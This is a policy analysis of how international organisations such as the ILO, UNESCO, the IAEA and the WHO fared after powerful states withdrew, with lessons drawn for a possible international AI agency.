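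Alternative leaders are the remaining states that can supply money, guidance or legitimacy in the hegemon's place. Each one offsets only 2.5 points of the 29-point loss, so it would take about twelve more of them to cancel it out. The paper counts a state as an alternative leader if it has high military, economic and human capacities and its trade does not depend heavily on the United States or, for recent years, if it belongs to the G20. Few such states are available to recruit.

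One weakness of the finding about relevance is that Heinkelmann-Wild judged each case from newspapers, think-tank reports and scholarly work, some of which must have appeared after the outcome was known. Commentators may have called cooperation without the United States pointless because they could already see it failing. The effect disappeared when the model used the size of the American economy instead of this judgement. That could mean importance in a particular field matters more than general power, as the theory holds, or that the judgements partly reflected the outcome they were meant to explain.

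The result for institutionalisation also depends on how one measures it. The combined index had a large effect, but delegated authority, a large bureaucracy and precise rules had no significant effect when Heinkelmann-Wild tested each separately. Debre and Dijkstra found that a large secretariat helps keep an organisation alive, but it may therefore do less to keep the organisation working at its old level after the hegemon leaves.

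These figures come from a 2021 working paper. In a later book manuscript, still listed as unpublished on the author's website, Heinkelmann-Wild adds case studies of the World Trade Organization, the Iran deal and two UN agencies, drawing on more than 60 interviews and background conversations. Its main explanation is leadership. Institutions held up when other Western governments and the organisations' own officials were willing and able to take over.

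### How many states come back

The estimate that states rejoin after about half of withdrawals is approximate, since von Borzyskowski and Vabulas put the figure at 40 per cent in 2024. Economically powerful states returned in 49 per cent of cases. None of the 12 organisations that the United States left between 1919 and 2011 died, and it rejoined 6 of them.

The six American absences lasted between 5 and 52 years, counting from the announcement of each exit, with a median of 14. A health or labour organisation can wait that long for a member to change its mind, but an agency that oversees AI might find that the technology had changed beyond recognition by then.

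Organisations had a lower risk of death if the departed state later returned, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that a state's return may strengthen the organisation. But a state can rejoin only an organisation that still exists, so some of the apparent benefit must arise because organisations that died early had no chance to regain members.

### Whether one exit leads to others

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that most exits from organisations are isolated, but that others are more likely to follow when an economically or politically powerful state leaves. If one withdrawal does set off others, its damage may take years to appear.

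When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 1996, the organization lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland pledged substantial extra money. But Britain left in 2012, and eight more states, including Denmark, had followed by 2017. UNIDO counts as a survivor throughout, and a study that stopped ten years after the American exit would have missed the later withdrawals.

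Exits seem to cluster more often in treaties. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counts 572 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which a state left a multilateral treaty while others stayed, compared with 74,255 ratifications in the same period. Only 222 of the 572 were initial exits, which suggests that well over half came after another state had already left the same treaty. Later states may have been imitating earlier ones, but they may also have been reacting to the same event, as when members left the International Whaling Commission over its 1982 decision to ban commercial whaling.

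An exit that harms the departing state can also discourage other members from leaving. Schmidt found that the remaining members of a treaty ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the departing state over the next seven years, while states outside the treaty did not react similarly. After Britain's difficult departure from the European Union, support for integration rose in other member states. The effect on an AI agency would depend on how the first departure went. If a state left and its companies then pulled ahead, other members would have a reason to follow.

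### Which institutions powerful states choose to leave

These statistics cover only institutions that states left, and states do not choose which ones to leave at random. A government that values an organisation has a strong reason to stay if it knows the organisation would collapse without its support. If it threatens to leave, the other members have an equally strong reason to give it what it wants. States may therefore rarely leave the most fragile institutions, which would make withdrawal look safer for institutions than it is.

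The United States considered leaving the International Coffee Organization in 1986. It bought about a quarter of the world's coffee imports, and observers doubted that the organisation's export quotas could work without it. Because the United States stayed, the data contain no exit for that year and cannot show what harm one might have done. The United States left in 1993 and returned in 2005. The organisation survived its absence, but that does not show whether it could still have run an effective quota system.

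The January 2026 list of 66 bodies that the United States plans to leave shows the same selectiveness. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of them on the list. It is not leaving the UN itself, where it has a veto, or the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. If the bodies on the list survive, that will be weak evidence of what would happen to the World Bank without the United States.

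Selection can also make a departure look more harmful than it was, because states sometimes leave an organisation that is already failing, as with the tin council. The news archives that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas relied on cover prominent organisations better than obscure ones. Members of a minor body may stop attending, and it can then die without any recorded exit.

Nobody has fully corrected for these problems. Heinkelmann-Wild planned to match similar institutions or model the decision to leave, but the 2021 results use neither method. The high survival rates are most informative about an AI agency that the departing state regards as a minor irritation, and least informative about one that constrains an industry the state considers vital, because states have seldom left institutions of that kind.

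## US withdrawals from the ILO, the IAEA and UNESCO as leverage for reform

A government that leaves an international organisation often wants to change it. It hopes the loss of its money and participation will persuade the other members to grant what it could not win by voting. The United States tried this at the International Labour Organization (ILO) in the 1970s and at UNESCO in the 1980s, and briefly used the same pressure at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1982. It got some of what it wanted from the ILO within three years. At UNESCO, reform came slowly, and later exits gave the United States less and less leverage.

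### When leaving should work

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states are more likely to withdraw when their preferences have diverged from those of other members and when their power is declining. A declining state expects to bargain from a weaker position later, so it has a reason to press its demands now. The United States was in roughly this position at the UN in the 1970s. Beigbeder (1979), in *The United States' Withdrawal from the International Labor Organization*, describes how the US-led Western majority of the 1950s disappeared as newly independent states joined.

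The remaining members have to weigh the harm a concession would do them against its likely benefit. Suppose the departing state's membership is worth *L* to them, a concession makes them worse off by *C*, and conceding raises the chance that the state stays or returns from *p*₀ to *p*₁. They gain by conceding if (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L* is greater than *C*.

Suppose *L* is 25 and *C* is 10. If a concession raises the chance from 20 to 80 per cent, it is worth 15, which is more than *C*, so the members should make it. If the state is leaving mainly for domestic reasons, a concession might raise the chance only from 40 to 60 per cent. It would then be worth 5, and they should refuse. They should also refuse if *L* falls to 8, because even the larger rise is then worth only 4.8.

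Withdrawal should work best as leverage for reform when the state pays a large share of the budget that other members cannot easily replace. Its demands need to be specific enough that the members know what would satisfy it, and modest enough for them to meet. The members also have to believe that the state will return if they comply.

The calculation treats the remaining members as a single actor, which they rarely are. In 1977 the United States paid 25 per cent of the ILO's budget, while 99 developing countries, each with as many votes as the United States, together paid 8.5 per cent. Many of the governments whose votes had angered Washington would have paid little to replace the US contribution, although they could still have lost services.

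A threat to withdraw can also work without being carried out, as it did at the Universal Postal Union. After President Trump threatened to leave NATO in 2018, other members moved faster towards spending 2 per cent of national income on defence. They had already agreed to that target in 2014, so the threat sped up a change that was under way.

### The ILO, 1975 to 1980

The ILO, founded in 1919, sets labour standards and helps countries apply them. Each member sends four delegates to the annual conference, two from the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each can vote independently. American complaints grew after 1970, when the organisation's new head gave a senior post to a Soviet official and Congress withheld half of that year's dues. In 1974 the conference condemned Israel for racial discrimination and violations of union rights without first asking an expert body to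 examine the charges. A year later it admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer.

In November 1975 Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, gave the two years' notice that the ILO's constitution required. His letter, which a later statement in the American Presidency Project quotes, declared that the United States did "not desire to leave". It made four complaints:

- governments controlled many of the supposedly independent worker and employer delegates;
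- the conference criticised human rights violations selectively;
- it condemned countries without due process;
- it spent too much time on political disputes outside its field.

The members could have addressed the last three complaints by changing how they voted and ran the conference, but the complaint about delegates was much harder to satisfy. Beigbeder points out that the conference had accepted delegates without real independence since 1927, when it admitted the workers' delegate from Fascist Italy, and that the United States had long gone along with this. A strict test of independence would have excluded delegates from a large share of the members.

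The notice of withdrawal had some effect. The conference passed fewer political resolutions, but in June 1977 it failed to adopt an American-inspired rule to screen out resolutions unrelated to the ILO's work. Delegates voted 134 to 2 in favour, but 219 abstained and the proposal failed for lack of a quorum. In November Carter ended American membership and promised to return once the ILO was "again true to its proper principles and procedures" (Carter 1977, *International Labor Organization Statement on the Termination of U.S. Membership*).

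Domestic politics probably decided the US withdrawal from the ILO. UNESCO and the WHO had also condemned Israel, yet the United States stayed in both. Beigbeder argues that the ILO was different because the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation) and the US Chamber of Commerce had decided to withdraw their delegates. President Carter's Secretary of State and national security adviser wanted to give the organisation another year, but he needed political support for his energy bill and the Panama Canal treaties.

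The US exit removed $42.3 million from the ILO's two-year budget of $169 million. The ILO cut $36.6 million and asked members to donate the remaining $5.7 million. By June 1978, 30 donors had given about $1 million more than that, with Iraq and Japan pledging $1 million each. The organisation abolished 110 of its roughly 2,600 posts, stopped publishing its Legislative Series and postponed meetings. Because the dollar was falling, it also needed another $22.5 million, more than half the amount lost through the US exit, to preserve the budget's real value.

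In June 1978 the conference rejected a draft resolution against Israel similar to the one it had adopted in 1974. Beigbeder thought the American withdrawal had contributed to the rejection. But several delegates also objected to the draft's comparison of the occupied territories with apartheid South Africa, and an ILO expert group had reported some improvement in the conditions of Arab workers, so the draft might have had trouble passing anyway. The members did not change the constitution.

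The United States rejoined the ILO in February 1980. In *International Labor Organization Statement on the U.S. Decision To Rejoin the Organization*, Carter (1980) credited the members with reinforcing due process, strengthening the independence of delegates and investigating abuses in several countries, including the Soviet Union. He had an obvious interest in presenting the return as a success. But a cabinet-level committee that included labour and business representatives also concluded that the ILO had moderated its political positions (*US decides to rejoin world labor organization*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1980), and the AFL-CIO supported the return. The exit and the threat before it probably influenced how the conference behaved, and the domestic groups that had wanted to leave accepted the changes as sufficient.

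By 1988–89 the United States was again paying a quarter of members' contributions, according to Multinational Monitor (1989), so the ILO was as exposed to a loss of US funding as before. The United States is now applying pressure by not paying its dues. Reuters' *UN labour agency freezes US official's appointment over unpaid dues* puts the US debt at 257 million Swiss francs ($328 million) in late May 2026. The ILO responded by cancelling an American official's appointment as deputy head, a post that usually goes to the United States as the largest contributor.

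American business has also changed its position. The Chamber of Commerce and nine other organisations signed *U.S. Business Community Urges Trump Administration Immediately Restoring/Continuing Funding* (2026), a letter asking the government to fund the ILO and remain a member. The signatories also want deep reforms, but they warn that American employers would lose their own vote at the conference if the United States left.

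### The IAEA, 1982 to 1983

The dispute at the IAEA began when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981. The agency suspended technical assistance to Israel, and its General Conference agreed to consider the following year whether to suspend Israel's membership rights. In a December 1981 assessment, now in the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, US officials concluded that an outright suspension would force the United States to walk out of the conference and reassess its participation. They also feared that a suspension would set a precedent for removing Israel from the UN General Assembly.

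In September 1982 the IAEA's conference rejected the credentials of the Israeli delegation. The United States reduced its presence at the agency and suspended its payments while it reviewed its participation, according to a United Nations record from that autumn. It kept its membership, so this was a short de facto withdrawal. President Reagan ended the boycott in February 1983, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (5)* (1983). At the next conference the United States warned that it would suspend its participation again if the members rejected Israel's credentials, the IAEA's record shows.

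This demand was much narrower than those at the ILO. The United States wanted the members to let Israel take part and did not ask the agency to change its inspections, staff or budget. Meeting the demand was still politically difficult. Iraq denied that it was politicising the agency and argued, in another United Nations record, that Israel had violated the IAEA's statute by attacking the reactor and defying the Security Council. The United States also had its own strong reason to return, since the agency's inspectors check that other states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

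The United States interrupted its participation in the IAEA over a vote about another country's delegation, although it had no quarrel with how the agency carried out inspections. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA, as some have proposed, could likewise lose a leading state's cooperation for reasons unrelated to AI if its members voted on one another's credentials.

### UNESCO's slow reforms after 1984

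In December 1983 the United States gave UNESCO a year's notice that it would withdraw. *Improvements Needed in UNESCO's Management, Personnel, Financial, and Budgeting Practices* (1984), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists the American complaints that UNESCO had involved itself in political issues outside its mandate, emphasised the rights of states over those of individuals in some programmes, let its budget grow without restraint, and managed its staff and money badly.

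The United States paid 25 per cent of UNESCO's dues, as it had at the ILO, but gave the organization little time to act on specific requests. Committee papers released by the CIA refer to an American letter of July 1984, less than six months before the exit, that made detailed suggestions for reform. UNESCO's Executive Board had already formed a 13-member committee to consider Western criticism, according to EBSCO's research guide. The United States also wanted states that paid more to have more voting power, as the Heritage Foundation's *Not the Time for the United States To Rejoin UNESCO* recounts. That would have required most members to vote to reduce their own influence.

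The United States left UNESCO on 31 December 1984, and Britain and Singapore followed a year later. Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Switzerland and West Germany threatened to leave but stayed.

The withdrawals immediately forced UNESCO into the spending restraint that the United States had demanded. UNESCO's regular budget had been growing by 7.9 per cent a year in real terms in 1984–85, but it shrank by 14.3 per cent a year in 1986–87. The total cut over those two years was about 27 per cent, close to the quarter of dues that the United States had paid.

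Management changed more slowly. GAO's *UNESCO Status of Improvements in Management, Personnel, Financial, and Budgeting Practices* (1992) found very little reform before November 1987, when the members elected a new Director-General to replace Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow. Conahan's *UNESCO Management Reforms Since the United States Withdrawal* (1992) gave Congress a dated list of 18 reforms. Four began in 1986, including clearer budgets and the first evaluations of what programmes had achieved. Two began in 1987 and the other twelve between 1988 and 1991.

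Some of the later reforms were substantial. UNESCO cut its activities from 2,041 in 1988–89 to 1,354 in 1990–91 and began to appraise staff on their actual work. But it had evaluated the impact of only 8 per cent of its activities since 1986, and about 73 per cent of its staff still worked at headquarters, almost the same share as in 1984.

The timing suggests that new leadership mattered more to these reforms than the exit. The exit may have contributed to the change of leader, since losing American and British dues probably weakened M'Bow's case for a third term. But his second term was due to end in 1987 anyway, and by leaving, both countries had given up their votes on his successor.

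The American offer to return also proved unreliable. The State Department decided in 1990 that UNESCO had not reformed enough. By 1993 UNESCO had acted on 8 of the 12 recommendations that the auditors had made the year before, according to GAO's *UNESCO* (1993), yet the United States stayed out for another ten years. When it rejoined in 2003, it cited UNESCO's budget cuts and better hiring. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas add that the Bush administration wanted international support for the Iraq war and its "war on terror". UNESCO's members could not have predicted that motive or satisfied it through reform.

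### UNESCO's falling dependence on the United States

The next break came in 2011, when UNESCO admitted Palestine. US law prohibits funding for UN bodies that do this, so American payments stopped, and the United States lost its vote in 2013, according to NE Global's *United States to Again Withdraw from UNESCO*. The law left American officials little room to offer money in return for smaller reforms, because satisfying it would have required the other members to reverse Palestine's admission.

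The United States announced its second withdrawal from UNESCO in 2017, citing anti-Israel bias, its own mounting arrears and UNESCO's failure to reform. When it left at the end of 2018, it had not paid dues for seven years, so its departure reduced UNESCO's funding little.

UNESCO responded by seeking other funding. Private contributions have doubled since 2018, UN News reports, and the overall budget has grown. The French Foreign Ministry's *United Nations* (2025) credits reforms that began in 2018 with building a stronger consensus among the members. Those reforms began in the year the exit took effect, but also soon after Audrey Azoulay became Director-General and after years of unpaid American dues, so they cannot be attributed to the exit alone.

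The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 under President Biden, with Palestine still a member, and agreed to pay about $619 million in arrears, according to Euronews. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute the return partly to UNESCO's better management and finances and partly to concern about China's influence. The change of president was probably decisive, since Biden's successor announced another exit two years later.

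| American exit from UNESCO | Share of assessed dues | Share of total budget |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1984 | 25 per cent | About 14 per cent |
| End of 2018 | About 22 per cent before payments stopped in 2011 | None from dues |
| End of 2026 | No comparable figure | 8 per cent, by UNESCO's own account |

The 14 per cent is calculated from figures the GAO published in 1984. The United States owed $86.2 million in dues for 1984–85, and voluntary funds of $233.9 million made up 38 per cent of the total budget, which was therefore about $616 million. Any American donations would raise the share. Some reports put the American contribution at about a fifth, probably because they use its share of dues and leave out voluntary funds. As a share of the total budget, UNESCO's dependence has fallen from about 14 to 8 per cent, a smaller drop than a comparison of 25 with 8 would suggest.

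The third US withdrawal from UNESCO, due on 31 December 2026, hardly looks like an attempt to bargain. The United States objected to Palestine's membership, "divisive social and cultural causes" and UNESCO's focus on the UN's development goals. According to TRT World, it called continued involvement contrary to the national interest and named no reforms that would bring it back. Other members have little to gain from concessions when they don't know what would be enough and have seen one US administration after another reverse course.

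*Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard 2025) describes UNESCO as protecting itself against "America risk". With each US exit, UNESCO learned to manage with less American money, which weakened the next US threat to leave. An AI agency could not protect its access to leading laboratories this way.

The threat of lost funding has failed elsewhere in the UN. In July 2026 the General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to extend the term of Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, even though the United States had threatened to reassess its funding and engagement (Brunnstrom 2026, *UN assembly approves mandate extension for rights chief, despite US warning*).

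Leaving also gives rivals more room to gain influence. Beigbeder found no evidence that the Soviet Union had gained undue influence at the ILO in the first months after the American exit. China has gained more at UNESCO, where by 2020 it was the largest contributor to the regular budget. Cottiero and Haggard argue that American disengagement has helped China and that China can now take the lead on UNESCO's standards for AI in education. When UNESCO's board chose Khaled El-Enany of Egypt as the organisation's next head in October 2025, the United States was still a member but did not vote.

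## Exits from the World Health Organization and the loss of its largest contributor

UNESCO had decades to adjust to smaller American payments, but the WHO, the UN's health agency, had only about a year. The WHO had lost major members once before, when the Soviet Union and its allies left in 1949 and 1950. Their exit cost it little money but damaged its claim to serve the whole world. In the American exit of 2025–26, the WHO lost its largest contributor and many of its outside experts, and it also lost about a quarter of its staff.

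### The Soviet bloc leaves

In February 1949, when the WHO was less than a year old, the Soviet Union resigned from it by telegram, along with Ukraine and Byelorussia, two Soviet republics with their own memberships. The three governments complained that the organisation was failing to control disease or spread medical advances, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Soviet Walks Out of the World Health Organisation*. Another report from that month, *Soviet Leaves U.N. Agency*, says they also thought its administration cost too much. They owed £87,500 of that year's £1 million budget, or about 9 per cent, but the Soviet Union had never paid its dues, so the withdrawals reduced the WHO's expected income more than its actual income.

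Bulgaria left later in 1949, and Romania, Albania, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary followed in 1950. This brought the total to nine members, although some accounts give seven, probably by counting the three Soviet memberships as one.

The smaller states had their own complaints. The historian Dora Vargha (2017), in *The Establishment of the World Health Organization*, describes countries with bombed hospitals and no Marshall Plan aid that wanted medicine and equipment, while the WHO offered them technical advice. Western countries regularly refused visas to Hungarian doctors who held international fellowships. A Hungarian memoir recounts how the Czechoslovak health minister asked the American delegation why the United States had held back half of a penicillin plant that his country had bought. With a larger budget, the WHO could have sent more supplies, but it had no power over American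 exports or other countries' visas, so it could not have met all these complaints even if the remaining members had wanted to.

The WHO's first head, Brock Chisholm, refused to accept the resignations because the constitution has no exit clause. As Vargha explains, some lawyers thought a state could not leave such an organisation unilaterally, while others thought membership depended on each state's foreign policy. The WHO compromised by calling the absent states "inactive members". It kept assessing their dues every year and waited for them to return. Meanwhile, Hungarian virologists and hospital directors kept working with Western colleagues outside the organisation.

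### The return, and the smallpox campaign

The Soviet Union announced in July 1955 that it would rejoin the WHO. By then it owed an estimated $3.7 million, according to *World Health Organisation*, a newspaper report from that month. The announcement came two years after Stalin's death, which suggests that a change in Moscow mattered more than any concession by the WHO.

The members settled the debt question in May 1956. The journal summary *World Health Organization* (1956) records that returning states had to pay their dues in full for the years in which they had taken part, but only 5 per cent for the other years. At that rate, $3.7 million in dues for inactive years would fall to $185,000. These terms made it easy to return, and because the states had never formally left, they did not have to reapply for membership. Hungary was the last to return, in 1963.

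The smallpox campaign gives some idea of what the WHO had been missing. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, told the World Health Assembly, the members' annual meeting, that eradicating the disease was possible and would benefit even countries already free of it. The proposal won broad support, and the Soviet Union donated freeze-dried vaccine, according to *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*.

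The World Health Assembly had taken up smallpox before the Soviet Union returned, so it would be wrong to conclude that the Soviet absence held up eradication for a decade. *Re-assessing the Foundations*, a history of the programme's early years, shows that the Assembly made smallpox a priority in 1948 and called for more work on it in 1950. Chisholm proposed worldwide eradication in 1953, but the discussion did not get far. The Soviet return added a powerful government's sponsorship and a supply of vaccine.

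*Smallpox Eradication*, an account of the campaign in Africa, reports that the WHO received few staff and little money for the work until 1967, when it began an intensified programme. The United States backed that programme, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led it. The Soviet absence may have delayed the campaign by a few years, but most of the delay came after the Soviet Union had returned to the WHO.

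### How the WHO came to depend on gifts

In its early decades, the WHO relied mainly on its members' assessed dues. By 2020–21 these covered only 16 per cent of its approved budget, according to a WHO news release (2025). In 2024–25 voluntary contributions brought in $5.9 billion, or 83 per cent of revenue, according to *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy research organisation.

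American payments followed the same pattern. The United States owed 22 per cent of all dues, the highest rate the rules allow, or between $109 million and $122 million a year from 2017 to 2024. Its voluntary contributions varied far more, from $105 million in 2020 to $694 million in 2022. Roughly four fifths of the $1.284 billion it paid the WHO in 2022–23 must have been voluntary.

This made the WHO more exposed than the 22 per cent figure suggests. No other donor had to replace the American gifts, and the WHO could not freely use other donors' earmarked money to fill the gaps. If one government pays for polio vaccination and another for outbreak specialists, the WHO cannot move the polio money to the specialists when their donor leaves. Some programmes can therefore run out of money while others remain well funded. An AI agency that paid its inspectors from earmarked grants would run the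 same risk.

The WHO had some warning that the United States might leave. In 2020 President Trump suspended American funding and gave a year's notice of withdrawal, which the United States could retract at any time before 6 July 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*. President Biden retracted the notice in January 2021 and restored the funding. That month the WHO's Executive Board set up a working group on the organisation's finances. In 2022 the members, including the United States, agreed to raise dues in stages to cover half of the core budget by 2030–31.

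### What higher dues replaced

The United States gave its second notice of withdrawal in January 2025. The US government cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from its members' political influence, according to the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). The government stopped all funding during the notice period.

In May 2025 the remaining members approved a 20 per cent rise in dues, the second in two budgets. The WHO calculated each state's dues as if the United States were still paying 22 per cent, then left that 22 per cent out of the budget, so the other members did not take over the American share. The totals below follow from the draft figures in the WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025).

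| Annual dues | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All members, including the United States | $574 million | $689 million |
| American share (22 per cent) | $126 million | $152 million |
| All other members | $448 million | $537 million |

The other members' dues rose by about $90 million a year, offsetting 71 per cent of what the United States owed in 2025. On paper, the WHO's income from dues fell by only 6 per cent, from $574 million to $537 million. But the members had already planned to raise dues to strengthen the organisation, and the American exit used up most of that increase.

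More than half of the extra money comes from China. Its dues rose from $87.6 million to $137.8 million, partly because of the 20 per cent increase and partly because the UN scale, which reflects the size of each economy, raised its share from 15 to 20 per cent. China became the largest payer of dues through these changes rather than by offering to pay more.

American voluntary contributions had no such replacement. *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the Biden administration had committed $490.3 million for 2024–25. The WHO would not say how much of it had arrived. An appeal to all donors for $7 billion over four years had raised $3.8 billion in pledges by March 2026.

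### The cuts

The WHO had planned a base budget, which pays for its regular work, of $5.3 billion for 2026–27, but its members approved $4.2 billion, 21 per cent less. That cut is relative to a plan, so it overstates how far the WHO's overall budget shrank. The wider programme budget, which also covers emergency operations, polio and several special programmes, fell 9 per cent, from $6.8 billion in 2024–25 to $6.2 billion.

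The WHO had raised about three quarters of the smaller sum of $4.2 billion by mid-January 2026 and about 85 per cent by early February. Its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the Executive Board that without the rise in dues "we would have been in a far worse situation", as Mishra reports in *Global health systems 'at risk' as funding cuts bite, warns WHO*. He also warned of "pockets of poverty" in emergency preparedness, drug-resistant infections and climate resilience. One would expect such gaps when donors choose what to fund.

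Reports differ on how many WHO staff lost their jobs in the first half of 2025. KFF puts the loss at almost 3,000 positions, or 22 per cent of staff. 林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, cites an internal WHO document that Reuters obtained and puts the loss at 2,371 of 9,401 staff, or 25 per cent.

Neither date can be right, because most of the departures must have come after the end of 2025. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the workforce was only 9.4 per cent smaller in December 2025 and was due to be nearly a quarter smaller by mid-2026. The figure of 2,371 fits that projection, whereas 3,000 would be 32 per cent of 9,401. KFF may have counted posts, including vacant ones, since Cullinan also describes a cut of about 22 per cent in posts.

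The WHO recorded 2,507 departures by 13 March 2026, including 1,232 people whose posts it had directly abolished. It also halved its senior management and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34.

### What continued without the United States

WHO members kept making rules. In May 2025, 124 states voted for the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. Eleven abstained, and the United States did not take part. Members have not yet finished the annex on how countries will share samples of dangerous germs and the benefits of research on them. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting and handling outbreaks, came into force in September 2025, although the United States says they do not bind it.

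The 2026 Assembly was the first without the United States. It still adopted 13 resolutions and more than 20 decisions, according to *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. They included the Assembly's first resolution on stroke and a ten-year strategy for emergency and surgical care.

Passing resolutions takes few resources, however, so it is a weak test of the WHO's resilience. Carrying them out takes staff and expertise, and the United States had supplied both. American officials worked inside the WHO, American laboratories served as its reference centres, and American scientists joined its missions to outbreaks. The US government recalled its personnel in 2025 and ended this cooperation. It has been considering a separate system for detecting outbreaks, and some American states are seeking their own partnerships with the WHO.

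Emergency work is a harder test of the WHO's resilience. The WHO supported countries through hundreds of health emergencies in 2025. But when the Assembly met in May 2026, during a new Ebola emergency in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the organization's emergency operations were $553 million short. The contingency fund, which pays for the first days of a response, held less than $20 million against a target of $100 million. Maria Van Kerkhove, the WHO's acting head of epidemic management, called the fund "dangerously low".

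These figures measure the WHO's reserves, not its performance in Congo. A small fund does not prove that help arrived late, because donors can pay for a particular outbreak once it is in the news. But an organisation that has to raise money after an outbreak starts is likely to lose time when the disease is easiest to contain. Countries still negotiate through the WHO, but its emergency response has become more fragile.

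### Whether China has taken over

In May 2025 China's vice-premier, Liu Guozhong, promised the WHO $500 million over five years. Seventeen months later, 林's Newtalk report found no record of any payment. China may still keep its promise, since the pledge has years left to run, but so far the pledge has done little to close the funding gap.

Even if paid in full, China's $500 million pledge would replace only part of the American contribution. It averages $100 million a year, whereas the United States paid about $640 million a year in 2022–23. If China counted the rise in its dues towards the pledge, about $250 million of the $500 million would be money it had to pay anyway.

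China does seem willing to lead in other ways, and it has nominated one of its health officials to succeed Tedros. A state can gain influence this way while spending much less than the previous leading state did, so its leadership does not restore the organisation's old budget.

### The unpaid dues

The United States has not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, and the WHO treats payment as a condition of leaving. According to RNZ (2026), the American secretaries of health and state complained that the WHO had "not approved our withdrawal" and was demanding compensation.

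The 2026 World Health Assembly avoided ruling on the US withdrawal, but it agreed to suspend the country's voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million remains unpaid (Health Policy Watch, *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*). This implies that the United States is still a member, because a state that has left has no vote to suspend. Gian Luca Burci, formerly the WHO's chief lawyer, interprets the decision the same way. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that he also expects the UN to keep listing both the United States and Argentina as members.

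Suspending a member's vote over arrears puts little pressure on a government that has already stopped attending, but it works on states that want to take part. Iran, for example, paid enough of its arrears to keep its vote at the same Assembly.

The WHO is treating the United States much as it treated the Soviet bloc, keeping its place open while learning to manage without its money. A later American government could probably return without applying for membership, but it would have to settle the debt. If the members offered the terms they gave the Soviet bloc in 1956, the United States would owe about $7.6 million in dues for each year of absence instead of $152 million. That would make it easier for the United States to return, but it would also make it cheaper for any large contributor to leave for a few years.

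## The Soviet boycott of 1950, and absence compared with obstruction

A hostile state that leaves an institution takes its money and expertise with it, as the United States did at the WHO, but it also gives up its vote. If that vote carried a veto, the remaining members may be able to do things the state would have stopped. In 1950 the Soviet Union boycotted the UN Security Council for six and a half months and missed the first votes on the Korean War, which it could have vetoed. The United States has instead stayed in the World Trade Organization (WTO) and blocked its appeals court.

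### The walkout over China's seat

The Security Council has five permanent members, each with a veto, and in 1950 it also had six elected members. China's permanent seat still belonged to the Nationalist government, which had lost the civil war to the Communists and retreated to Taiwan. The Soviet delegate, Jacob Malik, walked out twice in January 1950 in protest, according to *Soviets boycott United Nations Security Council*, a History.com article. The Nationalist delegate was in the chair during the first walkout, and Malik objected to rulings from "a person who represents nobody", according to Time magazine. Malik came back on 13 January to vote on a Soviet proposal to remove the Nationalists. It failed by three votes to six, with two abstentions, and he announced that he would stay away.

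Soviet delegates soon began walking out of other UN bodies where the Nationalists sat. A US State Department cable from that week, *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative*, suggests that Moscow hoped to please the Chinese Communists and to claim a victory when it returned after the Nationalists had gone.

That plan could work only if the other members felt they needed the Soviet Union, but the Council kept working without it. On 17 January, four days after Malik left, the Council adopted a resolution on arms control by nine votes to none, according to the UN's table of its 1950 meetings. It spent much of February on the dispute between India and Pakistan.

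### The votes on Korea

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, and the Council met the same day. Over the next two weeks it adopted three main resolutions on the war, all with the Soviet Union absent. At the time, a resolution needed seven votes.

| Date | Resolution | What it did | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 82 | Called for a ceasefire and a North Korean withdrawal to the 38th parallel | 9 for; Yugoslavia abstained |
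| 27 June | 83 | Recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack | 7 for; Yugoslavia against; Egypt and India did not vote |
| 7 July | 84 | Recommended a unified military command under the United States and let it fly the UN flag | 7 for; Egypt, India and Yugoslavia abstained |

Stalin had time to send Malik back to veto the second and third resolutions, but he did not. A Russian translation of the first resolution in the Wilson Center archive (1950) is dated 26 June and lists Stalin among its recipients.

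The Council could act because the Soviet Union was not there to veto its resolutions and the intervention did not need Soviet help. The United States had forces nearby in Japan, and more than a dozen other countries sent troops. The resolutions gave the intervention legal standing and the use of the UN flag, but they did not help end the war. The Soviet Union went on arming North Korea, China sent in its army later that year, and the fighting stopped only in 1953, with an armistice that required the agreement of China and North Korea.

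### Whether absence counts as a veto

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members" for any decision that is not procedural. The total number of votes required has since risen from seven to nine, but the phrase about permanent members has not changed. On 29 June Gromyko, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, cabled the UN that the latest resolution had no legal force because two permanent members, the Soviet Union and China, had been absent. By China he meant the Communist government. In a longer statement, reproduced in the CVCE archive, the Soviet government added that the resolution of 27 June had only six valid votes, since the seventh came from the Nationalist delegate.

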